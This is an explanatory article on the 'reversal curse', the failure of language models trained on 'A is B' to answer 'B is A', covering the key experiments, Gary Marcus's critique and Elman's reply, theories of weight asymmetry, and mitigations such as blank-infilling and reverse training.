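# The reversal curse: why language models that learn "A is B" may fail on "B is A"

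## What the experiments found

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model to recall a fact in one order when it has learned that fact only in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. In their best-known example, GPT-4 correctly answered "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when asked who the actor Tom Cruise's mother is, but failed to name Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says the result confirms a critique of neural networks that he published in 1998, while other researchers attribute the failure to how these models are trained.

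### Training, weights and context

An autoregressive language model produces text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens before it. Next-token training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each token of a training text from the preceding ones. Developers first train the model this way on a very large collection of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of texts, and researchers often use it to add new facts.

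The reversal curse concerns facts in a model's weights, meaning facts the model could only have learned in training. After training, the model no longer has the texts it was trained on, only the changes they made to its weights. A fact in context, by contrast, is in the prompt, where the model can read it while it answers.

In a fact trained as "A is B", A is the source and B is the target. A forward question gives the source and asks for the target, and a reverse question does the opposite. For example, "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is a forward question if the training text put Cruise first. Reversal accuracy is the share of reverse questions a model answers correctly about facts it saw only in the forward direction.

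Suppose a model trains on "*n* is *d*", where *n* is a name and *d* a description. Berglund and colleagues claim that afterwards P(*n* | *d*), the probability of the name given the description, is no higher than P(*n*′ | *d*), where *n*′ is a random other name. This is a stronger claim than that the model gets reverse questions wrong, because a model could answer wrongly even if training had made the right name more likely.

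Berglund and colleagues wrote descriptions meant to fit only one person, so that each reversed sentence follows logically from the original. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" implies that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, because identity is symmetric. "Uriah Hawthorne is a composer" would not work as a test, because it doesn't imply that any given composer is Uriah Hawthorne.

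"The Reversal Curse" calls the result a failure of logical deduction, but with a qualification. Language models are trained to predict what people write, which is not always what is true, so a model might in principle have deduced the reversed fact and still not produce it when prompted. The paper avoids this difficulty by also calling the result a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model has not learned from its training data how facts tend to recur in text. Writers vary the order of their sentences, so a collection of documents that contains "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" is more likely to contain a sentence that begins with the first woman in space and ends with Tereshkova's name, often in the same document. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence after training on the original, without needing to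 deduce anything.

### Invented facts

Testing this requires facts that a model cannot already have learned in either order. For their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write fictitious names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They sorted these at random into three subsets of 30 facts. The first always put the name before the description, the second always put the description first, and the third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. They trained the model on the third subset, but did not test it on those facts, to show it that facts of this kind can appear in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, making 3,600 short documents in total, and no document mentioned more than one of the invented people.

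They then fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on the whole set and asked the models about each fact in ten new wordings. The table gives the results for the largest model, GPT-3-175B. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. The last column comes from a separate test, where they put the fact in the prompt in the order shown in the first column and asked for it in the other order.

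| Order of the fact | Forward questions | Reverse questions | Reverse questions, fact in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50.0% score is lower than the 96.7% score partly because matching a name word for word is easier for a model than matching a whole description. The reverse scores are near zero in both rows. Picking one of the 30 names in a subset at random would have scored about 3.3%.

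Exact matching could hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at the probabilities. Using the subset with the name first, they prompted each model with the descriptions and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. They tested four model sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), with three fine-tuning runs each. Neither of their two statistical tests found a significant difference in any of the 12 runs. With only 30 facts per run, the tests could miss a small effect, but the averages show no sign of one. The wrong name had the higher average log-probability in 11 of the 12 runs, including the run with the lowest p-value, 0.07.

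Several changes to the training setup failed to remove the reversal curse. The researchers varied the learning rate and batch size, which control how far and how often training changes the weights, for the smallest GPT-3 model and Meta's Llama-7b, but reversal accuracy stayed near zero. They also enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact. They trained the smallest GPT-3 model on this set in a single run. For facts trained with the description first, it scored 99.9% when tested in the same order and 0.0% in reverse. Finally, they tried prompt tuning, which trains a short string of numbers placed ahead of the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged, on Llama-7b. After training on 30 variations of one fact, the model predicted Daphne Barrington's name no better from the correct description than from unrelated ones.

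The models could reverse facts given in the prompt, which rules out the simple explanation that they cannot reverse a sentence. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, reversed 100% of the facts that put the name first and 96.67% of those that put the description first. The prompts also included three worked examples, so the models had help with the format.

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result like theirs cannot rule out success with an untried setup. But the basic finding has held up in more recent fine-tuning experiments. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes tests on 100 pairs of real-life names, matched at random as husbands and wives or as parents and children. When the training data contained only the forward relation, reversal accuracy stayed at zero.

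The failure extends beyond sentences with "is". In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer questions. One set of instructions had the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and the other "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". Each set covered 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of the instruction being followed. On the other 100, the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time when it had put the answer first. Even those few correct answers were probably mostly guesses, since the answers are related in meaning to their questions and a model can sometimes pick the right one from those it saw in training.

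### Training from scratch and influence functions

All of these tests add facts to a finished model, and fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences may be a poor stand-in for pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, which appeared a few days after the paper by Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) instead trained models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the models to answer questions about half of these people, giving attributes and asking for the name, then tested them with the same kinds of questions about the other half.

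Accuracy on reverse questions was close to zero, even for the easiest task, which supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It remained close to zero when every person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of each. The result was the same for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral architectures, and for models about five times larger trained on 50 times as much data. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that attributes came before the name, but they point out that the question is then no longer a reverse one.

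This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuning tests because the models learned the facts during pretraining and were also trained to answer reverse questions about roughly 50,000 other people, so unfamiliarity with the question cannot explain the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". An experiment on particular architectures and training methods cannot establish a claim that broad, but the result is very clear for the ones they tested.

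In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern without training a model on new facts. They used a technique that estimates how much a training text would change the probability of a given output. They invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and scored many candidate training sentences by how much they influenced the model's probability of completing it with the name. Reworded sentences had high influence as long as the name came after the description.

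When the name came first, the influence dropped but did not vanish. The researchers then deleted the phrase about the first president of Astrobia from the reversed sentence, and the influence stayed the same. The remaining influence therefore came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone and was not evidence of partial reversal. They found the same with an invented substance, gleem, composed of hydrogenium and oxium.

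Translation showed a similar effect. For a 52-billion-parameter model translating English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly put the English before the Mandarin. Swapping the order cut the texts' influence by at least a factor of ten, according to Grosse and colleagues. In one example they print, the drop is smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a version with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020, so the English added little when it came second.

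Influence functions only approximate how a small change to the training data would affect a model that has already finished training. Grosse and colleagues warn that a full training run might teach a model to generalize across word orders in ways their method would miss. Allen-Zhu and Li's results make that less likely, because they trained models from scratch and the models still failed to reverse facts.

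### Celebrities and their parents

Whether the curse affects models in ordinary use is harder to establish, because nobody outside the developers knows what is in the training data. The Tom Cruise example comes from an experiment on this question. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of child and parent. They then gave GPT-4 each parent and asked for a child, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time. (A caption in the same paper puts the figure at 28%.)

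The 79% and the 33% come from different sets of questions. The second test used only the pairs GPT-4 had answered correctly in the first, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. Some selection is necessary, because testing a model on the reverse of a fact it never learned reveals nothing about reversal. But choosing pairs by success in one direction also favours that direction. Choosing parents whose children GPT-4 could name would have tilted the comparison the other way.

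For the reverse question, GPT-4 had to name a child of the parent, but a correct answer could be a sibling of the celebrity. To allow for this, the researchers asked each question ten times, with a setting that makes answers vary, and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. This scoring is generous, because a model with the same chance *p* of giving the name on every try scores 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, and a *p* of only 4% is enough to reach 33%. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports a rebuilt version of the dataset that lists all the children of each parent, so that a sibling can count as a correct answer.

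OpenAI may have fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which might also have lowered the score. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 models without such training. All of them did much better at naming the parent than at naming the child.

The parents' obscurity is a bigger problem. People write far less about Mary Lee Pfeiffer than about her son, Tom Cruise. The researchers hypothesize that sentences with the parent first are scarce in the training data, which would make the models' failures a case of the reversal curse. But the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is also rare, and a model might have trouble recalling anything from it, whatever the order of the original sentence. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers call their conclusions from it tentative.

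In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Berglund, Tong and colleagues noted that GPT-4 sometimes answers the Cruise question correctly when the prompt is worded differently. They expected it to fail more reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht. *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, an online comment thread, recommends asking for the parent first, to confirm that the model has learned the fact, and then asking for the child in a separate conversation. The child's name must not appear in the second conversation, because that would put the answer in the model's context.

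Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Both tasks use the same famous book, so the gap cannot be due to rarity, as it might be in tests with obscure names. But people also find it harder to recite a memorized text backwards, so this result is weaker evidence about logic than the results with invented facts.

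### Later models

The scores so far are from models released in 2023 or earlier, but the gap was still wide for memorized text a year later. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a test of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line of a pair, the model supplied the following line 82.7% of the time and the preceding line 34.3%.

For facts, a larger and more recent test shows a much smaller gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The direct question follows the order of the Wikipedia text, and the reverse question switches it. For example, one fact is that the band Love and Money formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson, so the direct question gives the band and asks for the bassist, while the reverse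 question gives the bassist and asks for the band. To separate failures of recall from ignorance, they compared the two directions only on facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to that point.

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. When GPT-5 answered immediately, it recalled 82.9% of the facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. When it could generate reasoning first, the gap shrank from nine points to two. The check on the original passage has the same answer as the direct question, so it might favour that direction, but Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they dropped the check and compared all the facts.

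When the questions were multiple choice, the reverse direction was no harder, and nine of the models did better on it than on the direct one. The researchers take this as evidence that the models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble retrieving it. That may not follow, because a model that had learned only the association from band to bassist could check each band listed in a reverse question and pick the one that leads to Bobby Paterson.

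Their data also support the worry about obscure parents. Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce, in their original context, 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered questions about the facts it could reproduce without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Rarity by itself makes recall harder, so it could well account for part of GPT-4's trouble with Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

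The nine-point gap for GPT-5 does not show that the reversal curse has nearly disappeared, because the model may also have been trained on text that gives the facts in the opposite order from Wikipedia. Other pages may well introduce Bobby Paterson before the band, and a model trained on both orders can answer both questions without reversing anything. The experiments with invented facts ruled out training on both orders, and in those reversal accuracy stayed at or near zero.

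## Gary Marcus's view that neural networks lack general rules

In September 2023, the month the paper on the reversal curse came out, Marcus wrote in his online newsletter that it vindicated much of what he had been saying about neural networks. He argues that the training data must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relationships, yet a model still fails to apply the symmetry to a new fact. He thinks this happens because language models have no explicit variables and no operations that work on whatever value a variable takes. In his view, such a model can do well on cases close to its training examples but cannot apply a rule beyond them, and no training set covers every case that comes up in the real world.

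GPT-4 can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when the prompt supplies the fact, but Marcus calls this matching a template and does not accept it as a defence of the model. In his view, if GPT-4 had grasped the relation, users would not have to phrase the question in a special way to get the answer.

The post traces the failure to three earlier works, which do not all make the same claim. The oldest is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think others closely related in meaning. For example, a person who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind works on structured symbols, and that neural networks could at most describe how the brain implements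 them.

Marcus writes that the reversal example was at the center of Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique, but the reversal curse only loosely matches their concept of systematicity. Systematicity is about which thoughts a mind can have, while the reversal curse is about which facts a model can infer. "John loves Mary" doesn't imply "Mary loves John", and a person who understands both may believe only one. A language model can handle a sentence in its prompt with Mary Lee Pfeiffer in either position, so it is systematic by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition.

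Marcus wrote the other two works himself. In a 1998 paper, he asked whether neural networks can learn the rule that the output is the same as the input. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he asked more generally how a brain or a network could represent rules. The 1998 paper is the closest forerunner of work on the reversal curse.

### The 1998 argument

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus argues against theories that describe the mind as networks of simple connected units, without symbols or rules. His argument is about universals, relationships that hold for every member of a class. He concentrates on universals that give each input its own output, because memorized answers don't help with a new input. The simplest is identity, *f*(*x*) = *x*.

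*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, illustrates the problem with a small set of examples:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test | 1111 | ? |

The people Marcus asked answered 1111. But 1110 fits the training examples equally well, since every output in them ends in 0.

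For the 1998 paper, Marcus ran a larger version of this test on networks with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. A network trained on all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers learned to copy them. A network trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0, failed to copy the odd ones because it put a 0 at the end. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

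Marcus explains this result with the idea of a training space. Suppose each input is a list of features with two possible values each, like the digits of a binary number. An input is inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared in training, even if that combination never did. If a network trains on 101 and 011, then 111 is inside the space because each position held a 1 in at least one example, but 110 is outside because no example ended in 0. In the table above, 1111 is outside because no training number ends in 1.

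The networks learn by back-propagation, a method that compares each output with the correct one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the connection from unit *i* to output unit *j*, the change in the weight is

Δ*w* = *η* × *a*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*t*<sub>*j*</sub> − *o*<sub>*j*</sub>) × *o*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − *o*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where *η* is the learning rate, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activation of unit *i*, *t*<sub>*j*</sub> is the correct output and *o*<sub>*j*</sub> is the actual output. If *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0, the whole product is 0. The rule for connections from the input units to the hidden units has the same factor. An input unit that is 0 in every training example therefore keeps the random weights it started with, whatever the rest of the network learns.

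The formula also contains nothing about the other output units, so learning to copy the first three digits does not improve the weights that feed the fourth output. Those weights were trained only on examples in which the correct fourth digit was 0. Marcus accepts that a final 0 is a reasonable conclusion from such data, but objects that people draw a different one.

One of the paper's examples is very close to the reversal curse. In 1986, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton built a network to learn family relationships, with a separate unit for each person. After training on 100 of the 104 facts about two families, it got at least three of the other four right. Marcus points out that it could not do this for people it had not been trained on. A person who hears that the sibling of Cain is Abel can infer that the sibling of Abel is Cain, but the network cannot. This follows from the formula,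 because training on the first fact activates Cain's input unit but leaves Abel's at 0, so the weights from Abel's unit do not change.

Training a network on odd numbers in one task did not help it handle them in another. Marcus first taught a network to copy both odd and even binary numbers, then taught it to write even numbers backwards. It did not extend the reversal to odd numbers. Marcus concludes that the training space is specific to each function. Numbers ending in 1, which are odd in binary, were in the training space for copying but not for reversing.

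A system that manipulates symbols avoids the problem because its rules refer to variables. It finds *f*(1111) by substituting 1111 for *x*, whether or not it has encountered that number before. Computers do something similar when they copy all the bits of a number in parallel. For the reversal curse, the rule would be "for all *x* and *y*, if *x* is *y*, then *y* is *x*". A system with this rule and one stored sentence about Uriah Hawthorne could answer questions in either direction. *Relations between Variables* contrasts such rules with a table of memorized facts, which gives answers only for the entries it contains.

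As evidence that people have such rules, the chapter describes an experiment with seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to strings of syllables that followed one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then heard strings made of new syllables. They looked longer at a flashing light beside the speaker when the new strings broke the pattern, so they had apparently learned something more abstract than the syllables. Marcus doesn't claim that all human learning is this general. When researchers secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations in a pointing task, people adjusted their aim mostly near those locations.

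Marcus accepts that some neural networks can follow rules. One example in the chapter is a network with one input unit, which can take any number as its value, and one output unit. If the connection between them has a weight of 1, the network copies every number. Marcus counts this as a way of building symbol manipulation out of network parts, and in the 1998 paper he recommends more research on networks of that kind. His criticism there is aimed at networks that have no built-in means of handling variables and must learn everything from examples.

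### The claim of vindication

The reversal curse supports Marcus's general complaint. Throughout training, the models were shown facts in both orders, yet they did not apply the pattern to new facts. A system that applied a general rule of symmetry to everything it learned would have done so. Some later researchers accept part of his diagnosis. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) links the failure to the problem of how a network keeps track of which things go together, but it also reports a neural network design that overcomes the curse.

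The 1998 proof is less relevant, because it covers only inputs outside the training space. Language models split an unfamiliar name into tokens that appeared many times in training, both as inputs and as prediction targets, so no part of "Daphne Barrington" corresponds to an input unit that was always 0. Marcus considered such encodings in 1998 and objected that a new item would often contain some untrained feature. The objection is fair for a network that was trained on at most five weights on a balance beam and is then given six, but it is weak for text, because any new name can be spelled with tokens from the training data.

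Marcus could reply that the training space is specific to a function, and that the models had never produced this name in answer to this question. But any new fact would then be outside the space until the model had trained on it in the order of the question, so the term "training space" would only restate the result it was supposed to explain.

The in-context results are a bigger problem for the claim. In the 1998 tests, the network only had to copy or reverse the digits it was given, so the input contained everything needed for the answer. The closest equivalent for a language model is a prompt that includes the fact, and the GPT-3 models could reverse facts given that way. In his paper, Marcus notes that people who see W X H become H X W, and H K X become X K H, readily turn S O C into C O S. The GPT-3 models did something comparable after three worked examples.

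This looks like an operation on arbitrary items, which the 2023 post says language models lack. A defender of Marcus could answer that these networks have learned to implement variables, a possibility that *The Algebraic Mind* leaves open for networks in general. That answer would keep the theory that general rules need variables but give up the claim that language models have no variables.

The failure is therefore narrower than the post suggests. The models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, but training does not store facts in a form they can use in both directions. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, a 2023 blog post, similarly proposes that the curse comes from how networks look up knowledge, not from a defect in their reasoning. Marcus's complaint still partly stands, since a model cannot reason from a fact it cannot look up.

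### Elman's reply

Marcus's use of the term "training space" had already drawn criticism from Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist who had designed one of the types of network that Marcus criticized. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman pointed out that "outside the training space" is ambiguous. It could mean that an input has a feature that never appeared in training, or that a familiar item appears in an unfamiliar role.

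Marcus's proof is about new features, and failure on those did not trouble Elman because animals show it too. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes, for example, do not develop the neurons that respond to them. Elman argued that infants seem to generalize to new stimuli better than networks do partly because they have already encountered the features of those stimuli outside the experiment.

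Elman thought it more important to ask how networks handle familiar items in unfamiliar roles, and he tested this with a network that learned to predict the next word in simple sentences. Its 1,000 training sentences used "boy" as a subject but never as an object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still gave "boy" a much lower score than other human nouns as the object of "talk to". After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" as a possible object. The word had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network had come to represent them similarly.

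Elman's network learned only that "boy" belongs to a class of words that can follow "talk to". The reversal curse also involves familiar items in unfamiliar roles, but to reverse a fact, a model has to pick out one individual from the class. Elman's result therefore does not count against Marcus, who had described this difficulty with a network that accepted both "Susan" and "Mary" after "John blickets", where "blickets" is an invented verb. When Marcus continued the training with "John blickets Susan" alone, the network came to expect "Mary" less, so each name needed its own training.

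GPT-3 had the same trouble with the invented facts. A model can use similarity between words to predict that a composer's name should come next, but not which composer's. On this point, Marcus's older argument fits the reversal curse well, even though the names are inside the training space.

### The comparison with people

In his 1998 argument, Marcus judges networks by a human standard, so it matters how well people reverse what they learn. In the comments on the forum post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, one of the paper's authors guessed that people also learn in one direction, but called the guess highly speculative. Most people can count down because they have practised it, but they struggle to say the alphabet backwards. They may learn facts in both directions by rehearsing both orders, as a student of Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". They may also recall part of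 a sequence forwards and rearrange it in working memory.

If that guess is right, people rely on a useful habit of rehearsal rather than the general rule Marcus sees. But the ordering effect seems much weaker in people than in language models. Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect in people as stark as the one in their experiment with invented facts. Poems and alphabets are long sequences, so the difficulty of reciting them backwards is weak evidence of how people remember a single fact.

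Marcus rejects the comparison with people as an excuse. He writes that nobody would want a calculator to be slower and less accurate at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100 × 13 just because a person would be, and that computers should make the best use of the information they have. That standard is reasonable for a tool, but in 1998 he used a different one, complaining that networks do not generalize as people do. Evidence about human memory is relevant only to that earlier complaint.

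### Practical importance

Marcus also writes that a system that fails at such a basic inference has "no business running all the world's software". He thinks the field needs new ideas, perhaps neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He compares the reversal curse to a counterexample in mathematics, such as the number 9, which is enough to refute the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

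The reversal curse refutes the claim that language models always generalize simple rules. Whether a model is fit for a particular job depends instead on how often the job requires it to reverse facts it learned in training. A model that works on software, for example, can usually read the relevant code in its context, where it can reverse relations easily.

A commenter on the forum post made a more general objection, called the "Approximator's Counter": when a system falls short of some ideal but does no worse at anything people care about, the fault may be in the ideal. The commenter argued that hardly anyone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and that if people began to, the answer would appear in training data and models could learn it directly. The commenter added that many sentences with "is" do not reverse. A white horse is a horse, but not every horse is white, so a model that reversed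 everything would make mistakes.

The point about "is" does not explain the results with invented facts, whose descriptions were designed to be reversible. One author also replied that even a relation that isn't symmetric can give information in the reverse direction. For example, if A is B's mother, sentences such as "B knows A" become more likely, so a model could benefit from linking B to A.

On the practical question, the paper's authors were closer to the commenter than to Marcus. One of them wrote in the same discussion that the curse did not seem to impede performance much, since people had not noticed it before, and that many facts appear in both orders in training data. But in a reply, the authors also named scientific research as an exception, because it may depend on facts too new or too neglected to appear often in training data.

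This exception limits the Approximator's Counter, which assumes that any fact people care about will appear in the order they need. For widely published facts, the effect now seems small, since Calderon and colleagues found a two-point gap when GPT-5 could reason first. But that result is weak evidence about facts that appear in only one training document.

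## The view that next-token training causes the failure

Many researchers attribute the reversal curse to next-token training, a more specific cause than a lack of variables. When a model trains on "A is B", the weight update makes B more probable after A, but it does not reward predicting A from B. If this explains the failure, training with a different objective (the quantity that training optimizes) should reduce it.

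### One training step

A very small model illustrates the argument. It has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and consists of a table with one weight for each pair of input and output tokens. To predict what follows A, the model takes the four weights in row A, raises *e* to the power of each, and divides each result by their total to get four probabilities. All the weights start at 0, so every token has a probability of 0.25 whatever the input.

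Now train the model for one step on the text "A B". The loss, which training reduces, is −log P(B | A). Its gradient for each weight in row A is the current probability of that output token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. This gives −0.75 for B and 0.25 for the other three. A step of size 1 subtracts these values from the weights:

| Input | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
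| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P(B | A) is now *e*<sup>0.75</sup> / (*e*<sup>0.75</sup> + 3*e*<sup>−0.25</sup>), or about 0.48. A second step raises it to about 0.65, and further steps bring it close to 1. P(A | B) stays at 0.25 throughout because it depends only on row B.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same effect in two simplified autoregressive models, one of them a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network used in GPT and Llama. According to the summary in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026), training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry.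 If the weights start at zero, the probability of B given A approaches 1, while the probability of A given B never exceeds that of a random guess.

This resembles Marcus's point that back-propagation never changes the weights from an input unit that is always 0. But weight asymmetry can also occur with familiar inputs. Even if B appeared as an input in thousands of other sentences, training would increase the weight from B to A only when A was the correct next token. The asymmetry argument therefore covers names made of familiar tokens, which Marcus's proof does not.

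### Separate lookups

The toy model keeps the two directions separate by design, but a real model reuses its weights across many facts, so an update for one prediction can easily affect others. The GPT-3 models answered questions in exact wordings that no update had rewarded, since those wordings never appeared in their training data. The lack of a reward for the reverse direction is therefore not a full explanation of the failure. A full explanation would also cover why the reverse does not improve as a side effect.

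Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training update on "A is B" may change the model's internal representation of A so that it contains information about B. Changing the representation of B too would be useful if the model later had to predict A from it. But the update is "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, not on predictions the model might have to make later. They add that a model could still have learned from earlier training to store facts symmetrically.

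Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of language models, gave a more detailed account in a Twitter thread and comments on the forum post by Berglund and colleagues. He compares a stored fact to an entry in a lookup table. For a model to recall Tom Cruise's mother, its early layers have to recognize the token "Cruise" with "Tom" before it, and later layers have to make "Mary", then "Lee", then "Pfeiffer" more probable. To recall her son, the model has to recognize her name and produce his. Recognizing a name and producing it involve different weights, so training on the fact in one order creates only the entry for that order.

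Nanda considered the reversal curse unsurprising and could not see a reasonable way for a model to implement the symmetry between "A is B" and "B is A". But part of this account is close to Marcus's. Nanda suggests that a model has no variable to use when it looks up a fact it has learned, but has something like one when the fact is in the prompt, where it can find the right name and copy it.

Some evidence from inside real models supports the idea that they store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. Berglund and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues, who developed a method for editing individual facts in a model's weights and found that an edit in one direction did not carry over to the other. They also cite Geva and colleagues, who describe facts as directed key-value pairs in certain layers. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, since neither project was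 designed to test reversal.

### Training in both directions

In the forum discussion, one of the paper's authors predicted that models such as BERT, which learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, would avoid the reversal curse because they must predict both ends of "A is B". The commenter who proposed the Approximator's Counter suggested training ordinary models on reversed text, and others agreed that this would probably work. Experiments soon supported both ideas.

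Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested GLM, a language model that can train in two ways. One is ordinary next-token training. The other is a form of masked training called blank infilling, which hides a stretch of text and trains the model to restore it one token at a time, using the words on both sides. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned GLM and Llama on the invented facts from the original experiment, then tested them on facts that put the name before the description:

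| Model | Training objective | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0% |
| Llama-13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0% |

The reverse scores under blank infilling are higher than the forward ones because, as in the original experiment, names are easier to match than descriptions. The gap between GLM and Llama could reflect other differences between the models, but the two GLM rows for each size use the same model and facts. GLM had also learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, but it still scored 0% after next-token fine-tuning. So whether GLM could reverse new facts depended on the objective used to train on those facts.

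Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama to masked training, with a method they call BICO. In Llama, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so simply removing this restriction would expose the model to relative positions it had never encountered. BICO avoids this by treating each later token as if it were the same number of places behind. The researchers then train the model to restore hidden tokens, but it works from left to right again when it answers questions.

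BICO raised Llama's reversal accuracy by about 70 percentage points, so a model pretrained only on next-token prediction can learn new facts in a form it can reverse. The method also improved English-to-Chinese translation after training on Chinese-to-English. Lv and colleagues still describe the training objective as only one factor behind the curse.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token training and changed the text. They trained models on every text twice, once in the normal order and once reversed. The simplest version reverses the order of all the words, so "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another uses software to find names, then reverses the word order but keeps each name intact. A sentence about Cruise's birth that ends "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes one that begins "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and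 ends "born was Cruise". A third cuts the text into segments of random length and reverses the order of the segments but not the words inside them.

They first tested these versions on an artificial task with random pairs of code names. The training data contained every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse as well, and the test asked for the other half in reverse. Accuracy depended on whether the names stayed intact:

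| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Segments of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the word order gives the model the missing association, but it also reverses the words within names. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model then struggles to put the names back in normal order, especially long ones.

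In tests on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, models with standard training never recovered a person's full name when given all six attributes. Training on text reversed with names kept whole raised full-name recovery to 99.0%, and reversing the order of random segments raised it to 99.8%. Reversing the text word by word failed on full names but recovered 99.3% of last names, which come first in a reversed name.

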